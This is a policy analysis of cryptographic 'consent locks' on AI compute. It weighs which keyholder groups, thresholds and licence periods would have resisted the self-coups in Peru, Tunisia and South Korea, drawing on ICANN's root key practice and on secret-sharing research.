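Thousands of citizens could hold keys to AI compute, and cryptographers have worked out how to hide each holder's identity until that person has passed the key on. An executive would struggle to find these people, let alone arrest them. But he wouldn't need to if most of the public supported him. In Peru and Tunisia, polls within days of the self-coups found that large majorities favoured dissolving or suspending the legislature, so a random sample of citizens would probably have let both presidents keep their compute.

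Spreading keys among citizens is still attractive because a citizen has no post that the leader can abolish by decree or fill with an ally. Citizens also live all over the country and, unlike a foreign ministry, have to live under whatever government results. A panel drawn by lot could also claim to speak for the public, which a retired judge with a key could not.

### The volunteers who guard the internet's root key

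The nearest working example is a group of 21 volunteers who help guard a key that much of the internet relies on. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check that nobody has forged the answer by following a chain of digital signatures back to this one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in special hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California.

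Fourteen of the volunteers are officers, seven for each site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN team that runs the key, requires three of a site's seven officers to be present whenever the hardware is active. The other seven volunteers hold shares of a key that unlocks an encrypted backup, and five of them are needed to recover the backup. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the 21 volunteers come from 17 countries, and 12 more people are in reserve. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN can volunteer.

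The arrangement works much like a consent lock that must be renewed every three months. The officers usually meet four times a year, and each meeting produces enough signatures for a quarter. If the meetings stopped, the signatures would run out, and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers.

In spring 2020 the pandemic stopped most of the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists four options: go ahead as planned, use only the three Virginia officers who lived in the United States, let staff in California hold the ceremony without any officers, or suspend signing. If nobody signed, ICANN expected look-ups to start failing around the world that July.

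ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the officers sent what they held to different staff members around Los Angeles and took part online. The ceremony took place on 23 April with seven people in the room, and anyone could watch. It produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

That was a sensible response to a pandemic, but a discouraging model for a compute lock. The officers hold keys to deposit boxes, but the boxes stay at the site with the cards that activate the hardware inside them. ICANN had considered drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied to the plan on a network operators' mailing list, warning that using the cards without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

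A president whose soldiers held the building could also use a drill. Both sites are in the United States, so the designers presumably never expected the volunteers to hold out against the American government. In a compute lock, citizens would have to keep the signing keys themselves, and staff could have no emergency procedure that worked without those citizens. A president planning a self-coup would also want a stockpile like the nine months of signatures produced in one sitting.

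The volunteers are also recognised experts rather than ordinary citizens. IANA publishes their names and countries, so an executive would know whom to look for.

### Holders whom nobody can find

Keeping the holders' names secret takes more than not publishing them, because somebody has to send each new holder a share of the key. *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, by Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, describes a committee whose members change regularly and stay anonymous even to the people who send them their shares.

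They designed it for blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. In a compute lock, the secret would be the key that signs renewals. Everyone on the register publishes a public key, which others can use to send them messages that only they can read. Each period then goes like this:

1. Each person's device runs a private lottery, combining its own secret key with a number that everyone can see. The winners can prove later that they won, but until then nobody else can tell.
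2. Each winner picks one person at random from the register to hold a share. The winner makes a fresh pair of keys, encrypts the secret half for the chosen person, and posts the result publicly without naming them.
3. Every device tries to open every posted message. The people whose devices succeed are the next committee.
4. The current holders split their shares into new ones and encrypt these with the fresh keys. They erase their own secrets and then post the encrypted shares.

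A key holder becomes visible only in the last step, and by then has nothing left that anyone could seize. Holders don't know who the other holders are, so one who is interrogated can't name them.

A corrupt winner can pick a corrupt holder. If an attacker controls a fraction f of the register, a seat is safe only when both the winner and the person they pick are honest, which has probability (1 − f)². On average, 64% of seats are safe when 20% of the register is corrupt, but only 49% are when 30% is corrupt. Honest holders lose their majority when f reaches 1 − √0.5, or about 29%.

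| Share of the register the attacker controls | Average committee size | Shares needed to use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 889 | 425 |
| 10% | 1,556 | 788 |
| 20% | 7,759 | 4,028 |
| 25% | 38,557 | 19,727 |
| 30% | Impossible | – |

The committees are this large because Benhamouda and colleagues allow the attacker less than one chance in 10³⁸ of getting the key. A country could accept a much higher risk and so need far fewer holders.

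### Making stolen shares useless

An intelligence service might steal shares one at a time over several years, long before a self-coup. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, describes a defense in which holders regularly change their shares without changing the key.

In the earlier example of secret sharing, the key was 7, the curve was 7 + 2x + x², and the five shares were 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. To refresh the shares, the holders add a curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 3x + 2x². Its values at the five points are 5, 14, 27, 44 and 65, so the new shares are 15, 29, 49, 75 and 107.

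The first three holders can still recover the key, because 3 × 15 − 3 × 29 + 49 = 7. A thief who stole the first two shares before the refresh and the third after it gets 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 49 = 34, which is useless. In the real scheme, every holder contributes a random curve of this kind, and nobody knows the sum of the curves.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the holders refresh their shares weekly, an attacker has one week instead of five years to steal enough of them. This works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period and the holders erase their old shares. The handover between secret committees also replaces the shares, so a lock could get both protections.

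Secret committees make key holders hard to find, and refreshing the key shares makes them hard to collect slowly. Neither measure helps if the holders want to give the executive what he asks for.

### Who keeps the register?

Someone has to make sure that every citizen on the register has exactly one key and that every key belongs to a real person. Governments usually keep such registers, so the executive could add invented citizens and use their keys to sign anything.

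The number of fake citizens a leader would need to add to the register depends on how popular he is. If 30% of real citizens would sign for him, he would have to more than double the register to reach 67% willing signers. If 60% would sign, he would have to add only about 21%. Officials could freeze the register before each election and store copies abroad, which would make a sudden increase obvious, but a gradual increase through several years of ordinary updates would be harder to spot.

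The lottery also requires some trust. An attacker may be able to influence the public number and keep changing it until more of his own people win. Benhamouda and colleagues allow for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, which partly explains why their committees are so big. They also assume that whoever creates the first shares is honest, since that person could keep a copy of the key. The root key ceremony addresses this risk reasonably well by using outside witnesses, auditors and a live broadcast.

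### A hundred citizens and a popular president

Suppose a lock requires signatures from 67 of 100 randomly chosen citizens. If 30% of the public backs the executive and only those supporters sign, the average number of signatures will be 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Sixty-seven signatures would be about eight standard deviations above the average.

| Share of the public who would sign | Chance that at least 67 of 100 sign |
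|---|---|
| 30% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

The lock is therefore almost a referendum with a two-thirds threshold. It protects very well against an executive whom most people oppose, but hardly at all against one whom four-fifths support. A larger panel only makes the result more certain. If 71% of people would sign, a panel of 100 approves about 84% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 that needs 670 signatures approves 99.8% of the time.

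If the executive can demand a new draw whenever he loses, 60% support gives him a 62% chance of at least one approval in ten tries, so the rules should limit redraws. Secret committees would also give his organised supporters more than their share of seats, because they can pick one another as holders. If half the public were willing to do that, they would fill about 75% of the seats, and his chance of getting 67 signatures would rise from 0.04% to about 97%.

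In Peru, the polling firm Apoyo polled Lima residents within 48 hours of Fujimori's self-coup. Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022) reports that 71% approved of dissolving Congress and 89% wanted the judiciary restructured. The poll covered only the capital, but Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, And The Neoliberal Autogolpe In Peru* also describes the self-coup as widely popular and links this to disenchantment with the traditional parties. Fujimori's approval was still above 60% a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993).

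Support in Tunisia was higher still. The Independent's *Poll shows strong support for Tunisian president despite turmoil* reports that 87% of 900 people surveyed supported Saied's measures, which included suspending parliament, and 3% opposed them. Emrhod Consulting carried out the poll between 26 and 28 July 2021, the first three days after he acted. But 42% of respondents were worried about the country's future, as Zoja (2021) points out in *Saïed had Carefully Paved the Way for the Suspension of Democracy*.

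Saied's approval rating rose from 38% in June 2021 to 82% after the self-coup, according to Brookings' *The day Tunisia's democracy died*. People who approve of a president would not necessarily authorize his use of compute. But a panel that voted by approval alone would almost certainly have refused him in June, when he was governing lawfully, and authorized him in August, after he had suspended parliament.

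Some of this support may have been shallow. Researchers writing for Good Authority found that Saied struggled to mobilise his supporters, online or in person. Signing takes less effort than attending a rally, but some supporters might still not bother. If a fifth of the supporters in each poll had ignored the request to sign, Saied's chance of getting 67 signatures would have fallen from near certainty to about 75%, and Fujimori's from 84% to about 2%. It would be unwise to rely on such apathy, because it would also stop the compute in ordinary weeks. Some respondents may also have been afraid to criticise the president to a pollster, but a frightened keyholder would have had the same reason to sign.

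A popular self-coup therefore defeats this design. Requiring more signatures would make that harder. If 90 of 100 keyholders had to sign, 71% support would almost never be enough, and 87% would be enough less than a quarter of the time. But any 11 keyholders could then stop a lawful government from using its compute, whether they were asleep, on holiday or opposed to AI on principle.

The crowd that opposed martial law outside South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 is not enough to show that citizens' keys would have handled that self-coup well. People who go out to face soldiers are not a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of the country's more than 50 million people would have refused to sign.

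The crowd also stood between the soldiers and the building, which citizens can't do with keys. Some members of a random panel would have slept through the night. If they had held a stop switch, their absence would have helped Yoon.

### Shutdowns, bribes, threats and lost keys

An executive afraid of the public may cut off the internet, as Egypt's government did for about five days in early 2011. This would block a stop order, as cutting the mobile network would. But under a consent lock with daily licences, the internet shutdown would also stop his own compute within a day.

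The executive might restore the connection only at police stations and ask citizens to sign there. He couldn't forge their signatures, but they would be signing in front of armed officers. If citizens held a stop switch instead, a satellite link or radio would help them order a halt.

Secret committees are vulnerable to a network shutdown. The protocol assumes every message arrives within a known time, and holders erase their old shares before they post the new ones. If the network failed during a handover, the country could lose the key for good. Holders could keep their old shares until the next committee confirmed receipt, but by then the executive would know who the holders were.

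Bribery looks cheap for a state. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 a signature, 67 signatures would cost $670,000 a day, or about $245 million a year. A popular executive would pay less, because with 60% support he would typically need to buy only seven signatures. He could advertise a reward instead of searching for the holders, since anyone on a secret committee can prove they have a seat by producing the fresh key they received.

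Regular handovers mean the president has to pay again each period, and larger committees cost him more. Buying all 788 signatures for the 1,556-person committee would cost about $2.9 billion a year at the same price. Advertising also exposes what he is doing, though he may not care if he has already suspended parliament.

An executive would find it harder to intimidate keyholders he can't identify, but their identities stay secret only until the handover. Holders who pass on their shares reveal that they served on the committee, and anyone can then check whether they signed the last renewal. Someone who refused to sign could stay hidden by not passing on their share either. If 34 or more holders did this on a committee that needs 67 of 100 shares, the next committee could not rebuild the key, and both the executive and the government that replaced him would lose the compute.

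Even a careful expert can leave a key where others struggle to find it. Dan Kaminsky, one of the seven people who held a share of the root key's backup, died in April 2021. Kim Davies, who runs the IANA team, told ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that neither ICANN nor Kaminsky's family knew where he had stored it. They took several months to trace it to a bank in another city. His family flew to New York, and the bank drilled open his deposit box.

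ICANN could have managed without his share, but replacing the whole set would have meant bringing all seven holders together during a pandemic. Davies said recovery needed four shares, but the written policy requires five.

Herzberg and colleagues offer a better remedy, in which the other holders rebuild a missing share for its owner without seeing it. But with millions of citizens, somebody has to decide whether each person asking for a replacement is the real owner. If one citizen in 20 loses a key each year, ten million key holders would make 500,000 requests a year, and a corrupt office could give many of the replacements to the executive's supporters.

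At the same workshop, the internet pioneer Steve Crocker said he had tried to calculate how many holders a simpler system would need to guard against both collusion and absence. He said the numbers had to be "enormously bigger". That favours drawing on many citizens, but it also means that more keys could be lost.

### Should citizens approve every renewal?

Requiring citizens to approve routine use would work only if they responded very reliably. Suppose a panel of 100 must provide 67 signatures each day. If 95% of people are willing to sign on an ordinary day but 20% miss the request, about 76% sign, and the panel falls short on roughly six days a year. If 30% miss the request, it falls short about half the time. Drawing a new panel each day would also take 36,500 people a year, and most would know little about what they were approving. People who had seen only harmless requests might sign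 out of habit on the day of a self-coup.

One advantage of daily approval is that the public could change its mind. The National (2021) reports that satisfaction with Saied had fallen to 72% by November, as the economy worsened. A panel of 100 would still have approved him about 89% of the time, but if his support had kept falling, a panel would eventually have refused him. By then, however, a president who had had access to the compute for months might have changed the register.

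Citizens could instead decide only whether to restart compute after a halt. Other keyholders would handle the daily renewals. The citizen panel would meet rarely, with time to hear evidence and find out what happened to the legislature. This suits people who have jobs and no training, and it avoids nearly all the accidental stoppages. The panel could also review a false alarm, though a lawful but unpopular government might have trouble getting its compute back.

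A popular executive could use the panel to bypass the other keyholders. If legislators refused to renew a licence and citizens alone could restart the compute, Saied could have appealed to a public that overwhelmingly supported him. The law should therefore require the citizens' approval in addition to the other keyholders' signatures. Requiring both would protect against an unpopular executive who had taken the legislators' keys, without letting a popular one bypass the legislators. The law could also put a narrow question to the panel, such as whether the legislature has met freely since the halt, although its members could still vote on whether they liked the president.

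## Which combinations of keyholders would have held in the three cases?

A lock that needed nine of fifteen keys would have failed in Peru if the keys had belonged to the holders' offices, but it would have held if the same people had kept their keys personally and refused to sign. The lock might have delayed the self-coup in Tunisia and would have made little difference in South Korea. These outcomes are hypothetical, since none of the three countries had such a lock and AI in 1992 was not powerful enough to need one.

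### Fifteen keys and nine signatures

Suppose legislators, judges, subnational governments, foreign parties and citizens hold three keys each. Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access, and splitting the keys equally is a simple way to apply that idea. Renewing the compute for 30 days takes nine of the 15 signatures, so any seven holders can block renewal by refusing to sign. The legislators', judges' and subnational keys are office-bound, and a lottery picks the three citizens. Assume for now that the foreign parties and the citizens all refuse to sign for a president who has closed the legislature.

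Fujimori could have collected nine keys in Peru by replacing officials. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, he removed 13 Supreme Court justices and the eight members of the constitutional tribunal on 9 April 1992, four days after the self-coup. Two weeks later he removed 130 more people, mostly judges and prosecutors. By choosing their successors, he would have gained the judges' three keys, and the regional councils he appointed from 17 April would have given him three more.

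It is less clear when Fujimori would have got the legislature's keys. Congress had no sitting members after April, so its keys should have been unusable until the new Congress began work, which was due on 1 January 1993. But Fujimori's first decree also gave the government the power to legislate. If the people who ran the lock had accepted the government as the legislature, he would have had nine keys within twelve days, but if they had insisted on elected members, he would have waited almost nine months.

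The new Congress might not have given him all three keys either. His alliance won 44 of the 80 seats, so if the parties had divided the keys in proportion to their seats, the opposition would have held one and he would have had eight in total.

Fujimori could have taken only six keys instead of nine if the subnational keys had gone to cities rather than regions. *Peru* (2021), a profile of the country's regional and local government, describes how appointees ran the regions until 2002 while the provinces kept their elected mayors, who would have held the city keys.

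In Tunisia the count rises more slowly. Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 and dissolved the municipal councils in March 2023. If he gained control of the judges' keys in between, his total would have gone from three to six to nine over 19 months. This count overstates his control, because he could not have used a suspended parliament's keys until he had filled its seats. But 19 months is the longest delay the lock could have caused, since he would probably have dissolved the councils sooner if they had been blocking his compute.

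South Korea's President Yoon would not have taken any keys during the six hours of martial law, because he had not replaced any judges, governors or legislators and had no time to. The lock probably would not have stopped him either, since a 30-day licence would have had less than a 1% chance of expiring in that time.

### Three citizens and a popular president

Those counts assume that the citizens refuse, but polls from Peru and Tunisia make that doubtful. If 71% of the public would sign, as the Lima poll on dissolving Congress suggests, all three citizens would sign about 36% of the time. Mauceri cites approval of up to 75%, which would raise the figure to 42%.

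Fujimori would then have had a fair chance of reaching nine keys on 17 April without the legislature, using six he had taken and three from willing citizens. In Tunisia, Saied had 87% support just after his self-coup, which would have given him a 66% chance that all three citizens signed. By November 2021 his support had fallen to 72%, which would have lowered that chance to 37%. He might therefore have reached nine as soon as he had the legislators' and judges' keys, while the councils were still in office.

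Against these two presidents, the citizens' keys were more likely to shorten the delay than to lengthen it.

### Changing one feature at a time

The table again assumes that citizens and foreign parties refuse. It also shows what happens in lawful times if all three holders in one group refuse to sign or can't be reached.

| Design | Peru | Tunisia | South Korea | If one group is missing in lawful times |
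|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine of fifteen, 30-day licences** | President gets nine keys in between 12 days and nine months | President gets nine keys by March 2023 | No keys taken | Compute keeps running |
| **Ten of fifteen** | President is one signature short | President is one signature short | No keys taken | Compute keeps running, but a second missing group stops it |
| **Nine, with at least one from every group** | President needs a citizen and a foreign party to sign | President needs a citizen and a foreign party to sign | No keys taken | Compute stops |
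| **Personal keys** | No keys taken if the holders refuse | No keys taken if the holders refuse | No keys taken | Compute keeps running |
| **24-hour licences** | President gets nine keys, after at least 11 days without compute | President gets nine keys, after up to 19 months without compute | No keys taken, with a 25% chance that the licence expires within six hours | Compute keeps running, but a fault that cuts off all the groups stops it within a day |

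A threshold of ten is the smallest change, and it leaves both presidents one signature short. But each could have asked the three citizen keyholders for it, and with 71% support, at least one of them signs about 98% of the time. Only a threshold of 13 would have forced Fujimori to find a foreign signature, because twelve of the keys are in the country. At that threshold, any three absent holders could have stopped the compute.

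In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means more security. Here, a higher threshold would cause few additional failed renewals as long as only one group is absent. If each of the other twelve holders is independently reachable 99% of the time, a renewal requiring nine signatures fails about once in 200,000 attempts, and one requiring ten fails about once in 5,000.

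Losing two groups is much worse. If the legislators are deadlocked and the foreign parties are withholding their signatures over a trade dispute, only nine holders remain. The original lock then needs signatures from all nine, and renewal fails in about 9% of attempts. A ten-signature lock cannot be renewed until either the deadlock or the trade dispute ends.

**A signature from every group.** Cryptographers know how to enforce this kind of rule. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) describes a scheme that sets a minimum number of participants from each group and a separate minimum overall. Its example requires four participants, with at least one from each group. A chip that checked ordinary signatures could do the same by keeping five lists of approved keys.

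In Peru and Tunisia, the outcome under this rule depends on the foreign parties, since the president can probably find a willing citizen. He needs only one of the three foreign holders to sign. If each has an independent 10% chance of signing for him (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 27%. Requiring two signatures from every group cuts his chance of getting enough foreign signatures to about 3%.

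The drawback is that any group can now shut down the country's compute, whether on principle, for leverage or by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had a small version of this problem in 2025. It had split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all of them to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his key, and nobody could count the votes (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association scheduled a second round of voting from 21 November to 20 December (IACR 2025) and required only two of the three trustees to decrypt the result. One lost key would no longer block the count, but two trustees could now collude.

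*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) offers a compromise, a scheme in which a certain number of groups must take part and each group has its own internal threshold. A lock could require four of the five groups, with two of the three holders signing in each. One group could then refuse without stopping anything. But a president who had taken three groups would need only two of the three citizens to get the fourth, and with 71% support he would get them about 80% of the time.

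Making the keys personal changes the result in Peru and Tunisia without giving any single group a veto. If the dismissed judges, legislators and councillors refuse to sign, the president has at most the three citizens' signatures, or six if the foreign parties also support him.

He would have to coerce the old holders. Suppose all three citizens sign, so he needs six of the nine dismissed officials. If each official has an independent 30% chance of giving way, he gets six about 2.5% of the time, and at 50% he gets them about 25% of the time. The 30% and 50% are invented too, and the chances may not be independent, because a president who has made one judge sign may find the next one easier to persuade.

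Peru's legislators would have been quite exposed to such pressure. The commission reported that the heads of both chambers were under house arrest at first and that several deputies were arrested. The government withdrew most legislators' bodyguards, except from those who supported it, and told them to return the pistols Congress had issued for their protection. Legislators also could not enter their offices, even to collect personal documents, so anyone who kept a signing device there would have lost it on the first night.

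Personal keys would also have expired before Fujimori left power in 2000. The term of the Congress he closed was due to end on 28 July 1995. If each legislator's key had expired three months after that, the legislators could have withheld their signatures for about three and a half years.

In lawful times, the main drawback is that nobody can replace a bad holder quickly. Peru's courts had problems with corruption and political influence before the self-coup, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992*. A personal key would have protected a corrupt judge as well as an honest one. Holders also die and resign, and their keys can't be used until the next scheduled replacement. If four of the fifteen holders had died or resigned, one group's refusal would be enough to stop the compute.

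Renewing licences every 24 hours instead of every 30 days wouldn't stop a president from taking keys, but it would stop the compute while he takes them. In the fast version of Peru, where he has nine keys after twelve days, 30-day licences would have left him without compute for 2.4 days on average. Usually there would have been no gap, because the old licence would still have been valid when he got the ninth key. With 24-hour licences, the average gap would have been 11.5 days.

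The drawback of a daily licence is that holders must handle 365 requests a year instead of about twelve. A dispute that takes a week to settle might pass unnoticed under a 30-day licence, but under a daily one it means most of a week without compute if enough holders are involved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that people could handle some renewal requests if chips can't send them digitally. That would be manageable once a month, but a heavy burden every day at every data centre.

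### Six free keys cannot restart the compute

Suppose Fujimori had taken nine office-bound keys out of the fifteen and then lost power, as he did in 2000. A government trying to restore the constitution would have only the six keys he never took, three fewer than the nine it would need to renew a licence.

No amount of computing power makes up the shortfall. The threshold that would stop a president with six keys also locks out his successors.

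His appointees might hand over their nine keys, but the new government couldn't trust those keys, because the appointees might have kept copies, and nine copies are enough to sign a licence. Refreshing the shares makes a few stolen ones useless, but anyone with nine old shares could already have rebuilt the whole key. The country needs new keys, and the chips have to accept them.

Chip designers can easily make it impossible for a restored government to reissue the keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests storing the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, but such a chip would reject licences signed with the restored government's new key. The designers would therefore have to include a way to reissue keys from the start, for example a second fixed key that can only approve a new list of keyholders. The holders of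 that second key would matter at least as much as the other fifteen.

Tunisia reaches the same position by March 2023, with nine keys taken and six free. South Korea never reaches it, because all fifteen holders would still have had their keys the next morning.

### Who should issue the new keys?

The surviving holders could choose replacements for the others. Simply requiring a minimum number of signatures wouldn't make this work, because the president has nine keys and his opponents have six, so he could meet any minimum that they could.

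The rule would have to name particular groups. It could require two foreign parties and two citizens, since the president cannot appoint either group. But a president with Fujimori's level of support would have got both citizens' consent about 80% of the time, so the foreign parties would in effect have decided.

If the keys are personal, more of the surviving keyholders are former officials, who could be arrested for signing a reissue. Fujimori's government increased the penalties for exercising official functions without authority, and many people told the commission that the change was aimed at ousted legislators and other opponents. A prosecutor could point to a former judge's signature on a new list of keyholders, but could not easily point to anything if the judge had only declined to renew a licence.

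**Reissue by foreign parties** avoids that danger, but foreign governments may accept a mere promise to restore democracy. About two weeks after the self-coup, Fujimori announced a 12-month return to democracy, with regional and municipal elections on 8 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Given 12-Month Plan for Democracy*. He later postponed the municipal elections to late January 1993, and the regional elections did not take place while he was president.

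On 18 May, Fujimori promised the region's foreign ministers to hold an election for a new congress. They recommended that the Organization of American States help with the election if he kept his promise. If the same ministers had controlled new keys, they might have offered him those keys six weeks after he closed Congress, in return for that promise.

The ministers would also have had to decide who was president. The dissolved Congress had sworn in Fujimori's vice-president, Máximo San Román, as a rival president, but he never controlled the state. Giving San Román the keys would have put the compute beyond Fujimori's lawful reach, though the data centres would still have been in territory that Fujimori's soldiers held. The ministers chose to negotiate with Fujimori, so they would probably have dealt with him over the keys too.

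**Reissue after a new election** would have worked badly in Peru, although it sounds more legitimate. According to the *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992*, observers judged the November 1992 election fair, although the two largest parties boycotted it. A rule that required only a certified election would have been satisfied within eight months of the coup, and Fujimori's majority would have chosen at least some of the new holders.

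That majority also made the earlier dismissals harder to challenge. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 48/00* concerns Walter Vásquez Vejarano, one of the 13 Supreme Court justices Fujimori removed. A decree of 27 April 1992 barred legal challenges to the removals, but he sued anyway. In January 1993 the new Congress declared all of Fujimori's decrees since the self-coup valid, and in March the Supreme Court relied on this to reject his claim, according to the Peruvian government. In January 1998 he was still asking the commission to decide his case. If he had held an office-bound key, a reissue that followed the new Congress's laws would have confirmed his successor as its rightful owner.

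A stricter rule would count only elections held after the leader who closed the legislature had left office. In Peru, it would have kept the compute locked for more than eight years. By then the chips would have been obsolete, and Fujimori would presumably have bought unlocked ones.

| Who issues the new keys | What might have happened in Peru | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Surviving holders** | Six opponents could not outvote nine appointees without a rule that favoured particular groups | Former officials risk arrest, and citizens may back the president |
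| **Foreign parties** | They might have given Fujimori new keys in May 1992 in return for a promise | Other governments choose between rival presidents |
| **A new legislature, after any certified election** | Fujimori's majority could have issued keys from January 1993 | An election legitimises the takeover |
| **A new legislature, after the leader has left** | No new keys until after November 2000 | The lock may stay shut for years |

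The strict election rule looks safest if two of the three foreign parties must also sign. An election shows which government the public wants, and the foreign signatures make it harder for a president to leave office in name only and rule through an ally. But foreign governments could withhold new keys from a properly elected government, as British institutions have withheld Venezuela's gold.

A long outage would do less harm if the chips could still do some jobs without a licence. Petrie and colleagues would exempt small clusters, approved models and commonly run simulations unrelated to AI, so a weather service could keep forecasting through a constitutional crisis.

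### How the five groups compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the historical cases and the proposed designs. The first two columns rate risks, so "low" is good. Legitimacy means how readily the country's public and officials would accept the group's right to stop the compute.

| Holder group | Risk of being taken | Risk of being silenced | Speed in a crisis | Legitimacy | Exposure to a popular executive |
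|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislators** | High with office-bound keys, lower with personal ones | High, especially if they must meet in one building | Hours, if they are free | High | Medium, because he can win the next election |
| **Judges** | High with office-bound keys, lower with personal ones | High, because there are few of them | From hours to months | Medium to high | Medium, because the public may support a purge |
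| **Subnational governments** | High if the centre can replace them, otherwise low | Medium, because they are spread out | Hours | High locally, disputed nationally | Medium, because his party may govern many of them |
| **Foreign parties** | Low | Low | Fast to refuse, slow to agree on a restart | Low | Low, though they may have their own reasons to support him |
| **Citizens** | Low if the register is honest | Low one by one, high if he cuts the network | Slow | High if a fair lottery picks them | Very high |
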